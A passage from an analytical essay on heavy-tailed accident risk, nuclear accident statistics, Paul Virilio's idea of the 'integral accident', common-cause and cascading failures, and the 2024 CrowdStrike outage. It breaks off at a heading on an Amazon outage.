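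An average like this doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. Hydropower would kill an average of about one person a year in the same town, but in most towns and most years it kills nobody. Canary Media's *Chart* attributes hydropower's death rate largely to the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed more than 170,000 people.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the total. Human height isn't heavy-tailed, since adding the tallest person in the world to a group of a thousand hardly changes the group's average. Wealth is, because adding the richest person changes the average completely. A common model for such quantities is the Pareto distribution. If accidents cost at least *u*, the chance that one of them costs more than *x* is

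(*u*/*x*)^α.

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is 3, accidents ten times as costly are a thousand times rarer, but if α is 0.55, they are only about 3.5 times rarer. In the second case, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 2.8 times as much to the average as the previous one, so the average is infinite unless something limits the cost of an accident.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, calculated the figure of 0.55 for nuclear accidents since 1980. They collected 174 events from published sources, covering mines, fuel plants and transport as well as reactors. They included an event if it killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They measured severity in dollars, adding $6 million for each death, and based their main estimates on events costing more than $20 million because smaller ones often go unreported.

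The number of these costly events per reactor fell from the 1970s onward, dropped again after Chernobyl in 1986, and then leveled off, with about one event a year worldwide. The median cost of an event also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after. But extremely costly events became more likely relative to typical ones, and Fukushima alone made up almost 60 percent of all the damage in the data.

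An invented example shows how such a combination is possible. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents in one decade, each costing $10 million. In the next decade, with the same amount of use, it has nine accidents costing $5 million each and one costing $800 million. The number of accidents falls by 90 percent, the typical accident costs half as much, and the total cost falls from $1 billion to $845 million. The average cost per use therefore falls by about 15 percent, but the worst accident costs 80 times as much. A manager who watched only the number of accidents, or even the average cost, would see improvement and miss the increase in the worst loss.

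Wheatley and colleagues went further and argued that the largest accidents, which they call dragon-kings, don't belong to the same distribution as the rest. On a logarithmic scale of radiation released, accidents become steadily rarer up to a value of 5, and then four lie close together between 7 and 8. They suggest that an accident that passes a certain threshold becomes uncontrollable because one failure leads to another. This resembles Virilio's idea of an accident that spreads, which he modelled on Chernobyl. The statistical support is thin, however. Their test used 15 accidents, including the four outliers, and one of the four, at Kyshtym in 1957, happened at a Soviet plutonium works for nuclear weapons. When accidents were measured by cost instead of radiation, the evidence for a separate class was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

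Their forecasts were also unstable. In 2015 they gave an even chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), which by then covered 216 events, changed the period to 60 to 150 years. The cost ranking changed too. The preprint ranked Fukushima as the costliest accident by a wide margin, whereas a list from the University of Sussex puts Chernobyl first, at $259 billion, and Fukushima second, at $166 billion. The researchers had warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty" and emphasised that they were not comparing nuclear power with other sources of energy.

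Some of the most damaging criticism came from two of the three authors, Wheatley and Sornette, who joined Kröger, the risk researcher whom Matthewman cites, and others to build a new database of about 900 events. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as much better than the earlier one. The new data confirm the heavy tail, since three accidents account for about 80 percent of the total cost. But the paper also counts what the industry spent on refitting other plants after an accident. This raises the cost of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident from around $11 billion to between $110 billion and $225 billion, and gives a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama a cost of at least $32 billion.

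Both of these events happened before 1980, when the tail was supposedly light. If refits count as damage, much of the contrast between the two periods may disappear. But refits could be seen as an investment in safety, and the authors say that those after Three Mile Island could arguably be left out. Either way, the finding that a few accidents dominate the total is much more secure than the finding that the worst accidents became worse.

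### Whether the industry learned

Researchers also disagree about whether the nuclear industry has learned from its accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016) studied every accident in which a reactor core had melted, estimated that one occurs for every 3,704 years of reactor operation, and found little or no sign of learning. They thought more than one such accident could happen within the next decade. No power reactor melted down in the following nine years, but this is hardly evidence against them, because with around 400 reactors running, there is almost a 40 percent chance of going that long without a meltdown at their estimated rate.

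Core melts are so rare that any improvement in safety would be hard to see from them alone. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, therefore used near misses, adding up the probabilities that further failures would have turned each one into core damage. By this measure, the risk at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They estimated the expected cost of accidents at roughly a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, similar to that of wind and solar power and several times lower than that of fossil fuels.

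The near misses are probably the better evidence, because there are hundreds of them, but the method can miss kinds of accident that nobody has modelled. The American regulator's own risk models omitted 30 percent of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. Ayoub and Sornette (2022) used a still larger set of near misses in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, and again found a heavy tail and a separate class of extreme events. They attribute 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the system, and think that new designs aimed at those causes could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one in 300 years.

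### What railways and ships learned

Most of these improvements would not have surprised Virilio, since he conceded that technologies develop by surpassing their accidents. But his two examples, the block system and the SOS signal, show something slightly different from what he intended.

Early railways kept trains apart by time. A man beside the line held each train until a set number of minutes after the last one, which failed if the earlier train broke down out of sight. The block system instead divides the line into sections, and signalmen admit a train to a section only when the telegraph confirms that the previous one has left. The inventor William Fothergill Cooke recommended this in Britain in 1842, but many companies resisted the expense for decades. In 1889 part of a crowded excursion train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh in Ireland and hit the train behind it, killing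 about 80 people, many of them children. Within months Parliament gave the government power to impose block working and continuous brakes on passenger lines. When Virilio refers to a Brussels meeting of 1880, he may have been thinking of the first International Railway Congress, which met there in 1885.

The Titanic's operators sent SOS, alternating it with an older distress call. The signal worked, but the Californian, a steamer much closer than the ship that came to the rescue, didn't receive it because its only radio operator had gone to bed. So governments afterwards insisted on a continuous radio watch. They also set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic, which still operates.

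In both cases engineers already had the remedy, and the disaster persuaded governments to impose it. This supports Virilio's critics, because it shows that people can often know what to do before anyone dies. It also supports his complaint about the propaganda of progress, because people didn't act on what they knew. Some nuclear accidents are closer to what he had in mind. According to the 2015 preprint on nuclear accidents, the principle of multiple barriers against radiation came from the Windscale fire of 1957, and newer designs that cool a reactor for long periods without mains power came from Fukushima.

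Knowing how to prevent accidents is still not enough to prevent them. In 2018–2022, airline passengers in Barnett and Reig Torra's least safe group of countries died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly similar planes and can read the same accident reports, so much of the difference must come from money, training and inspection.

In Featherstone's reading of Virilio, small accidents stabilise technical progress. Engineers push a machine until it has no margin for error, a crash uses up the excess, and they rebuild the machine and carry on. He compares this with René Girard's theory of the scapegoat, in which a community close to general violence turns on a single victim and so restores peace. Local crashes would then play the victim's part by keeping technology from a final catastrophe.

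The comparison misleads in one respect. Killing a scapegoat may calm a crowd, but a derailment makes the railway safer only if someone finds the cause and changes something. Featherstone's reading still contains a sensible idea, that an industry without small accidents might be worse prepared for a large one. The same possibility appears in the preprint's remark that better control of complex systems often suppresses small events but makes extreme ones larger. Crews who never encounter a fault get no practice in handling it. But airlines have reduced small and large accidents together, partly by making pilots rehearse failures in simulators, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

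### When the first accident is too large

People can learn from an accident only if some of them survive, still have the technology, and have a reason to keep using it. Even a fairly small accident can end a technology. The fire that destroyed the airship Hindenburg in 1937 killed 36 people, far fewer than many shipwrecks, but passengers never returned to airships in large numbers. Society lost very little, since planes were about to replace airships anyway, but an accident from which society itself could not recover would be much more serious.

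Every method described so far is weaker for such an accident. Nobody can measure its rate, because the count is zero until it is too late. If a technology runs for *n* years without an accident, and the risk is constant, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. After 50 years, that limit is still about 6 percent, which would be a very high risk for a catastrophe. An accident that would have killed everyone also can't appear in anyone's records, however likely it once was.

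The remaining option is to learn from tests, near misses and smaller accidents of the same kind. This can work. In March 2011 the tsunami that wrecked Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres down the coast, where a single surviving power line helped the operators keep control and avoid a meltdown. But warnings are easier to recognise afterwards. In December 1999 a storm partly flooded the Blayais plant in France and cut off some of its power, and French engineers raised their standards of protection. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues list Blayais as a forerunner of Fukushima, but what happened there did not prevent the Japanese accident eleven years later.

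Engineers learn most from smaller accidents when these resemble the large one and other plants are still running where the lesson can be applied. After a crash, the other aircraft of that type can be grounded, repaired and flown again. This would not be possible if the first failure struck every aircraft at once.

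## The integral accident, or failure everywhere at once

Virilio called a failure that strikes everywhere at once the integral accident. He defined it most clearly in two conversations from 1996, when he was still calling it the global accident. In *The Silence of the Lambs* (Oliveira and Virilio, 1996), he contrasted a train that derails in Paris or Berlin with an accident that would "occur simultaneously to the world as a whole." He told Petit that the accident would affect the entire planet, or at least "the majority of people concerned by these technologies."

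These two definitions differ more than they seem to. In July 2000 a Concorde crashed near Paris and killed 113 people, and the next month the authorities withdrew the certificates of every other Concorde. Most people who flew, serviced or travelled on Concordes lost the use of them. By the looser definition this was a global accident, though only a dozen Concordes were left. So the definition should require some absolute scale as well as a share of users affected, and Virilio usually had the whole world in mind.

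### One term for five things

The name kept changing. In 1997 Virilio told Der Derian about a "general accident" and, in the same answer, a "virtual accident" whose power nobody had yet understood. After NATO's air war against Serbia in 1999, Virilio and Armitage, in *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, discuss an "integral and globally constituted accident." The conversation between Virilio and de Kerckhove adds an "absolute accident." New names would do no harm if the thing stayed the same, but Virilio used them for at least five things:

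- a common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a part, a design or an input;
- a cascade, in which a failure spreads from one unit to the next;
- a live event, which happens in one place while people everywhere watch it;
- a compound disaster, in which accidents of different kinds join into one;
- the "accident of the real," in which virtual reality displaces actual reality.

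His words to Oliveira suggest a common-cause failure, since a cascade takes time to spread. But he also compared the integral accident to what people at the stock exchange call systemic risk, the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others, which is a cascade. Cutting the links between units can stop a cascade, but it doesn't help if every unit already contains the same fault.

The live event comes from Virilio's work on television. He told Wilson in 1994 that all future wars and accidents would be live. He told de Kerckhove that the Industrial Revolution had standardised products and opinions, and that the hidden accident of the new technologies is to synchronise the world's opinions and emotions. His best example, which he gave to Armitage, is the beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles policemen. Someone filmed it and sent the tape to a television station, and Virilio said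 that riots had broken out within hours.

In fact the riots broke out in April 1992, almost fourteen months after the police beat King, on the day a jury acquitted the officers of nearly all the charges. They started within hours of the verdict, so fast news can set off a fast reaction. But the tape had been on television for more than a year by then, and the verdict surely affected the timing more than the speed of the broadcast did. Live television also synchronises people's attention, but that isn't enough to synchronise their emotions. When people watch a football final together, half of them are miserable when the other half are delighted.

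Virilio's example of the accident of the real was the flight simulator. The US Air Force built simulators to save fuel, and the hours pilots spent in them came to count as flying hours. For Virilio, this meant that a substitute had replaced part of reality. He told Wilson that a glass would break if he dropped it, but that a virtual glass damages the reality of glasses in general. He expected people to live with two realities, as they hear with two ears, and thought the virtual one might eventually dominate.

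Nothing fails in this story, because a simulator that trains pilots is doing what its makers wanted. Virilio could reply that he meant "accident" in Aristotle's sense, as something that befalls reality. He did call it an accident "of a very different nature," and he said he was not scared by it, just interested. But an accident in that sense shares only a name with the breakdown of a worldwide network.

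Compound disasters explain the word "integral" best. In his later text on the museum, Virilio described an accident "incorporating a whole host of incidents and disasters in a chain reaction," natural as well as man-made, and belonging to no particular technology or region. Although the French *intégral* ordinarily means complete, this description suggests an accident that integrates others, not simply a total one. Cubitt (2020), in *Virilio and Total Thought*, connects this integration with Virilio's way of thinking. Virilio treats train wrecks, car crashes and the atomic, information and genetic bombs as only "ostensibly discrete" accidents, and his criticism tends to become as total as the thing he criticises.

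Virilio's three bombs show how loosely he could join things together. He credited the idea to Einstein, and in 1994 he told Wilson that the three were the atomic bomb, the computer bomb and the demographic bomb, by which he meant population growth. In *L'Accident génétique* (Virilio and Sina, 2000), the third bomb had become genetic. He did offer one real connection, that computers had made genome research possible. But the accidents on a list form a compound disaster only if one causes another or makes it worse, as the tsunami of March 2011 did when it wrecked the nuclear plant at Fukushima.

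Steve Redhead, who edited *The Paul Virilio Reader*, objects that Virilio discusses the accident too generally for a rigorous sociology to do much with it, and thinks Virilio is better understood as an artist than as a social theorist. The objection is right about the term as Virilio used it. If a stock market crash, a televised attack and a flight simulator are all examples of the integral accident, it is hard to think of an event that would count against the idea. Virilio might answer that he left ideas implicit so that readers could develop them. That is a fair answer as long as readers may also drop some of the term's meanings. The meaning he asked people to anticipate rationally is a worldwide breakdown, whether by common cause or by cascade.

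### How far an accident can reach

Virilio's remarks contain an argument that such a breakdown is possible, which can be set out in four steps:

1. An accident reaches as far as the technology in which it happens.
2. Electronic transmission reaches everywhere at the speed of light.
3. Decisions at that speed leave people no time to act.
4. So an accident that strikes the whole world at once becomes possible.

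This also shows how Virilio got from the shipwreck to the integral accident. In the conversations with Petit, he lists the ship, the train and the plane with their wrecks and crashes, and a few sentences later he warns of the global accident. From the slogan he can infer that worldwide transmission must have some accident of its own, but not how large that accident will be. His claim about its size depends entirely on the first premise.

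As it stands, the premise is false, because an accident can reach much less far or much further than the technology that causes it. Railways cross continents, but a derailment in Siberia doesn't derail trains in Portugal. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 stood in one building, but two days later its fallout set off an alarm at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Worldwide harm also doesn't require a worldwide technology of transmission. The influenza of 1918 travelled by ship and train, and killed tens of millions of people on every inhabited continent.

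A connection spreads a failure only if it can carry the fault itself, rather than just news of it. Showing a plane crash on television doesn't damage other planes or the viewers' televisions, but a faulty software update passes its fault to every computer that installs it. So the premise should say that a failure can reach as far as the connections that carry it, or as far as the part that the failing units share. This claim is weaker than Virilio's, but it is true and still allows for very large accidents.

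### The speed of light

Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont's objections apply to the second premise. They show that Virilio often gets basic physics wrong. In one passage he says that a "logistic equation" gives the product of a body's mass and its speed. That product is momentum, whereas the logistic equation describes processes such as the growth of a population with limited food. Their complaint about his use of relativity also applies to what he told Armitage, that the speed of light "becomes the world."

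Virilio knew about the Sokal affair. When Sina moved from physical to biological metaphors, Virilio questioned the move, but added that he was no Sokal and wasn't accusing him of abusing a metaphor. Virilio's own best defence is that his premise needs hardly any physics. A signal in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so it takes roughly a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the earth. The argument would be the same if it took a whole second. But if the exact speed doesn't matter, neither does the fact that it is a physical limit, which Virilio had stressed heavily.

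Another objection is that if fast transmission were enough, the integral accident would have been possible in the nineteenth century. Electrical signals were already crossing countries in the 1840s, and by 1872 people in London could telegraph Australia. Something similar did happen at the beginning of September 1859, when a solar storm induced currents in telegraph lines across Europe and North America. Within hours, lines on both continents failed or behaved erratically. Some operators received shocks, but the storm otherwise did very little harm because people did not yet need the telegraph to buy food or run a hospital.

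De Kerckhove came close to this point when he told Virilio that electricity was the first "tidal wave" and that everything since had continued it. Signals travel at nearly the same speed as in 1859, but far more things now depend on them. When Virilio spoke to Oliveira in 1996, just over 1% of people used the internet. In 2025 the International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people used it and 2.2 billion did not. Many of those 2.2 billion rely on ports, banks or power companies that would stop without it. Virilio's "everywhere" is still an exaggeration, but a much smaller one than when he said it.

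### No time to act

Virilio's third premise conflates the speed of a signal with the time people have to respond. People can prevent serious harm if they notice the trouble, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. Faster signals can make the harm come sooner after the first sign of trouble, which is what worried Virilio. They can also speed up the response, because people hear about the trouble sooner and can act from far away.

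The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 shows how much the second effect can matter. The waves reached the nearest coast of Sumatra in about twenty minutes, Sri Lanka and Thailand in about two hours, and Somalia in seven. Scientists in Hawaii had detected the earthquake within minutes, but the countries around the Indian Ocean had no shared warning system, and tens of thousands of people died on beaches where a telephone call could have warned them in time. Kenya's authorities heard of the waves and cleared the beaches, and one person died there, compared with around 300 in Somalia. About 230,000 people died in all, and many of them needed more real time, in Virilio's sense.

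A mistake made quickly can take much longer to do lasting damage, which leaves time to act. In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. The payments went out in moments, but when some of the lenders refused to return the money, the bank went to court and after two years won the right to recover what they had kept.

So the premise holds only where harm comes quickly and people can't easily undo it. Virilio told Sina about trading systems in which electronic interfaces deal with one another and no individual takes part, although a trader still gains or loses by the result. In such systems, *h* can be much shorter than any human *r*. But *r* doesn't have to include a human decision, because engineers can build a machine that stops the system automatically, although that machine might stop the wrong thing or act at the wrong time.

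These repairs make the argument longer and less dramatic. A fault can reach anything that is linked to its source or shares the faulty part. Electronic networks now provide such links and shared parts in almost every country, and many of the things people need depend on them. Some faults do harm faster than anyone can stop them. A harmful failure could therefore strike many countries at nearly the same time, though the argument doesn't show that one ever will, or that it would strike everyone. This conclusion is close to Virilio's most careful statement, in which he told Petit only that there was a risk of such a failure, but it is much weaker than his boldest ones.

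### Chernobyl

Virilio's examples fit his argument less well than one might expect. He returned to Chernobyl more than to any other disaster, and in his later text on the museum he called its "long-term drama" emblematic of the general catastrophe. The accident did affect a wide area. Some British farmers still needed permission to sell their sheep in 2012 because radioactive caesium had stayed in the upland soil.

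The Chernobyl accident began in one reactor and did not spread to the others. The remaining three reactors at the plant went back into service, and the last of them ran until December 2000. The fallout took days to cross Europe, which gave people who knew about it time to act. Poland gave iodine to about 18 million people, most of them children or teenagers, to keep their thyroid glands from absorbing radioactive iodine. Soviet officials, who had known first, waited about 36 hours before they evacuated the nearest town. That delay was a political failure and was not caused by faster technology.

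Virilio used Chernobyl mostly as an analogy. He told Der Derian that interactivity is to real space what radioactivity is to the atmosphere, and warned Petit that telecommunications could reproduce the effects of badly managed radioactivity. Fallout thins out as it spreads, whereas a faulty program arrives at full strength on every computer that receives it, so a digital failure could be more uniform than Chernobyl. It could also be easier to correct, because a company can send out a corrected program as easily as it sent out the faulty one, provided the computers still start, and there is no equivalent fix for caesium.

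### Markets, attacks, waves and genes

The stock market crash of October 1987 is a better example. Virilio told Oliveira that it was a possible symptom of the coming global accident. All the major stock markets fell that month, some of the worst falls came within about a day of each other, and no one had planned the crash, so it counts as an accident if markets can have accidents. But the American central bank promised to supply the banks with money the morning after the American market crashed, the American economy kept growing, and American share prices returned to their old peak within about two years. The crash mainly harmed share prices, which is far from a catastrophe, and Virilio seems to have accepted this when he called the analogy insufficient.

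He was less careful about the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. He told Armitage that automated trading programs had set it off, and that the crisis and the war in Kosovo were the prelude to the integral accident. Most economists blame fixed exchange rates and heavy short-term borrowing in foreign currencies. The crisis also moved slowly. Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997, and South Korea didn't ask the International Monetary Fund for a rescue until November. This was a cascade, but governments had months to act, even if they often acted badly.

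By October 2008, other people were applying Virilio's term to that year's financial crisis. *Paul Virilio on the fiancial 'crisis'* (Rene, 2008) reposts an interview from *Le Monde* whose introduction calls the crisis the most accomplished example of his theory, with victims who lose their homes instead of their lives. *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis* (Armitage, 2008) passes on a note from the translator Patrice Riemens, who called the crisis the perfect illustration of the integral accident, "if there is one," and said Virilio was bound to comment on it. The crisis was a better case than the one in 1987 because it put millions out of work in many countries, but it unfolded over more than a year rather than all at once.

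The same interview lists Chernobyl, 11 September and the tsunami as subjects of Virilio's exhibition in Paris. If the journalists meant the 2004 tsunami, they were mistaken, because the exhibition had closed in March 2003. The tsunami would also be a poor example of an integral accident. It harmed people in fourteen countries, but its single cause was an earthquake, and no technology failed unless the lack of a warning system counts as a failure. Virilio's phrase about a catastrophe both natural and man-made could cover the tsunami, but then the integral accident would no longer be something that technology has invented.

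The attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate, so they weren't accidents. Redhead replies that they were also a failure of intelligence services and airport security, which is true, but failing to prevent a deliberate act doesn't make it an accident. For Virilio, the important thing was that people everywhere watched the towers collapse in real time. De Kerckhove added that the first plane had drawn the world's cameras to the towers, so they were already filming when the second hit about twenty minutes later. This makes 11 September the clearest example of a live event. But the killing took place at three sites, and almost everyone who watched was physically safe.

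Virilio deliberately called attacks accidents. He told Armitage that the integral accident would replace war as the continuation of politics by other means. His examples from Kosovo were the graphite bombs NATO used to shut off much of Serbia's electricity and the decision to cut Serbian television off from its satellite. It is reasonable to think that a state might deliberately cause the kind of collapse that could also happen by mistake, and the people affected may not be able to tell the difference for hours. But anyone trying to prevent the collapse needs to know whether an enemy is looking for the weak point or whether it will fail by chance.

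The genetic accident hasn't happened, and it isn't clear what would count as one. In his later text on the museum, Virilio calls it a "knowledge accident" and a major philosophical catastrophe, which suggests that the harm lies in what people would know rather than in anything escaping from a laboratory. He was more concrete in his conversation with Sina, where he said he had read that the geneticist Craig Venter (misprinted as "Greg Wanter") believed that about 300 genes were enough to make a living thing. Virilio feared that people who set out to make a superman would also make a subhuman, because in his century talk of supermen had always come with talk of subhumans.

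That is a serious moral worry with an obvious history, but it concerns what people might do on purpose over generations, so it is neither an accident in the ordinary sense nor simultaneous. (In 2016, Venter's institute did make a working bacterium with only 473 genes.) An escaped engineered virus would be a much better candidate for a worldwide accident, but it would spread only as fast as infected passengers travel.

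### Five criteria

The cases that fail are useful, because each lacks something that the idea requires. Five criteria follow from them and from Virilio's own statements.

1. Shared cause. The failures come from the same fault, or one leads to the next. A bad week in which unrelated things break doesn't count.
2. Breadth. The accident harms people in many countries and in more than one part of life. It isn't enough that they hear about it.
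3. Simultaneity. The harm begins everywhere within a period too short for people in one place to learn from what happened in another.
4. No time to intervene. Serious harm comes before people, or the safeguards they have installed, can stop it.
5. No recovery from outside. So much has failed that no unaffected region, organisation or older technology can take over or send enough help.

Insurance shows why a shared cause matters. Suppose each of 1,000 towns has a one percent chance of a disaster every year. If the disasters are independent, about ten towns suffer one in an average year, and in most years the number is between 4 and 16. The other towns can easily pay for the repairs. Now suppose one cause strikes either all the towns or none. The average is still ten a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year every town is hit, so no town is left to pay for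 the others. Virilio wrote that the general catastrophe would far exceed the disasters that insurance companies cover. He was right in a stronger sense than he explained, because insurance only works if most customers don't suffer losses at the same time.

The last criterion also makes sense of Virilio's theme of an enclosed world, which otherwise seems merely gloomy. He told Der Derian that future generations would feel imprisoned in a world that fast information had made small, and he spoke to de Kerckhove about "enclosure," the world closing in on itself. This is hard to check as a prediction about feelings, but in practical terms an enclosed world has no outside from which help could come.

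An event can meet some of the criteria and not others. The first three determine whether an accident is worldwide, and the other two have more to do with how much damage it does. The four events in Virilio's repertoire that have happened compare as follows.

| Event | Accident of a technology? | Shared cause | Breadth of harm | Simultaneous? | Time to intervene? | Help from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
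| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | One reactor | Much of Europe | No, it spread over days | Yes, for much of the harm | Yes |
| Stock market crash, 1987 | Arguably | Linked markets | Most stock markets, little else | Nearly | Little at first | Yes, central banks |
| 11 September, 2001 | No, an attack | One plot | Three sites, with a worldwide audience | Within two hours | Very little | Yes |
| Tsunami, 2004 | No, a natural hazard | One earthquake | Fourteen countries | No, it took hours | Yes, except near the earthquake | Yes |

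Outside help reached the victims of all four, so none of them was an integral accident in the full sense.

### Whether an accident can be the same for everyone

Steve Matthewman argues that accidents harm people unequally, which the table does not show, and that talk of a disaster striking the whole world can conceal who actually suffers. The tsunami supports his argument, since Oxfam surveyed villages in Aceh afterwards and found that many more women than men had died, in the worst case four times as many. Men were more likely to have been at sea in boats or working inland, and more of them could swim. Chernobyl's fallout was also uneven, and was heaviest where it happened to rain.

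Virilio can accept all this and keep his definition, but he has to give up the suggestion that a global accident makes the whole of humanity a single victim. An accident may reach everyone at the same moment without hurting everyone equally, just as a power cut reaches a whole street but is much more dangerous for a neighbour on a ventilator. His wording to Petit also allows for people who escape altogether.

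Inequality also affects the fifth criterion. The people harmed least are usually the ones who can send help, so an accident that harms people unequally may be easier to recover from than one that harms everyone equally. It may also be easier to ignore, if the people who could prevent another one hardly noticed it.

A false alarm that started a nuclear war would come closest to meeting all five criteria. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to judge the report and correctly decided it was false. If he and his superiors had believed it, a single fault could have led to the destruction of cities across the northern hemisphere within hours and left few countries able to help. Virilio told Armitage that the atomic bomb had caused only a specific accident and that the age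 of the locally situated bomb was over. But missiles were already fast enough to cause the accident he feared, even though they travel far below the speed of light and take about half an hour to cross from one continent to another.

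## How connected systems fail together

Except for nuclear war, which he passed over, Virilio's examples of the integral accident fell short of the idea. Three other failures come closer, and the companies and regulators have published detailed timelines of them. In July 2024 a faulty update crashed more than eight million computers because they had all received it. In October 2025 a fault in one Amazon database spread from service to service for most of a day. In May 2010 trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour.

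### Backups that share a fault

The usual protection against a failure is a spare. Suppose a hospital has two generators, and each has a 1 percent chance of not starting in a power cut. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent.

But both generators may draw fuel from the same tank, or the same mechanic may have fitted the same wrong part to each. Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from causes like these, which stop both. There is then a 0.1 percent chance that a shared cause stops the pair, and each generator also has a 0.9 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance that both fail is

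0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 0.11 percent, which is nearly eleven times the figure for independent generators. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction β (beta). If each unit fails with probability *p*, two units fail together with probability

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

When the units are reliable, almost all of the chance of losing all power comes from β*p*. Adding a third generator of the same kind therefore lowers that chance only from 0.108 percent to 0.100 percent. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth lowers it to 0.02 percent with only two generators.

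A spare of a different design is usually worth more than another copy of the same machine, but it also costs more, because staff have to learn two machines and stock two sets of parts. Companies tend to standardise for this reason. When everyone has the same product, such as an operating system or an AI model, a fault in the product itself has a β (the share of failures that hit every copy at once) close to one. β is also hard to measure, because testing each generator separately can show how often each one fails but not how often they fail together.

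### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early so that malicious software can't start before it. An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

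Because new attacks appear constantly, CrowdStrike separately sends out small files, between new versions of Falcon, that describe what Falcon should look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of these files. In February 2024 the company had added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this method listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every file accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it.

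On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software a file that required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checked the file approved it because it was written as if Falcon would receive 21 values, but Falcon received only 20. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value past the end of the list, reached an invalid part of memory, and crashed Windows. When a computer restarted, Falcon loaded early, as designed, and crashed it again.

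CrowdStrike had tested the new feature by hand, with 12 automated test cases and in a stress test, and had already sent out several files that used it without trouble. None of these seemingly independent checks combined a specific requirement in the 21st field with the 20 values that Falcon actually received, so they all missed the mistake for the same reason. This was a common-cause failure, as was the later failure of the computers.

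CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and Sky News went off the air in Britain.

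The crash didn't pass from one computer to another, so disconnecting an office from other offices would not have protected it. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes didn't crash. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were also unaffected because they don't use the file. Many customers had set Falcon to delay new versions so that other people would find the bugs first, but that setting didn't apply to these files.

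The company now releases such files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. If a faulty file goes to 1 percent of the computers first, and the company notices the crashes before going further, about 80,000 computers fail instead of 8 million. But the other 99 percent wait longer for protection against a new attack. Fast releases were meant to provide that protection sooner, a purpose that Virilio's account of speed tends to leave out.

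CrowdStrike couldn't fix most of the crashed computers by sending out a corrected file, because they didn't stay on long enough to receive it. Somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, which also required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. The file had spread in little more than an hour, but undoing the damage took ten days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

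### When one failure causes the next

A cascade needs no shared fault, and its size depends on *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure then leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

The expected total is 2 failures if *R* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. A company that links its systems a little more closely, raising *R* from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the average cascade ten times larger, even though each failure still causes fewer than one other on average.

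When *R* reaches 1, the sum no longer has a limit, and a cascade can run through everything connected to it, though it often dies out first. Suppose each failure has a 60 percent chance of causing two more and a 40 percent chance of causing none, so that *R* is 1.2. The chance *q* that the cascade dies out must satisfy *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², because either the first failure causes no others or both of the cascades it starts die out. The solution is two thirds. Such a system could easily survive several cascades in a row, and its managers might take this as evidence that it was safe.

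*R* usually changes during a cascade, although the formula treats it as fixed. It falls as fewer units are left that can still fail, and it rises if the remaining units have to take over the work of those that failed.

More links don't always raise *R*, either. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi studied banks that lend to one another and found that the effect of dense links depends on the size of the shock. In a hypothetical case, ten banks can each absorb a loss of $10 million, and an eleventh fails, leaving $80 million unpaid. If it owed all the money to one bank, that bank fails too, but if it owed equal amounts to all ten, each loses $8 million and survives.

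Now suppose the unpaid debt is $150 million. If the bank owes it equally to all ten, each loses $15 million and fails. If it owes the money to only two banks, which owe little to anyone else, the damage stops with those two. Dense links absorb small shocks but transmit large ones. Virilio was right that connection can enlarge an accident, but it can also make more ordinary ones smaller. How well a system handles small shocks is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a large one.

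### The Amazon outage of October 2025

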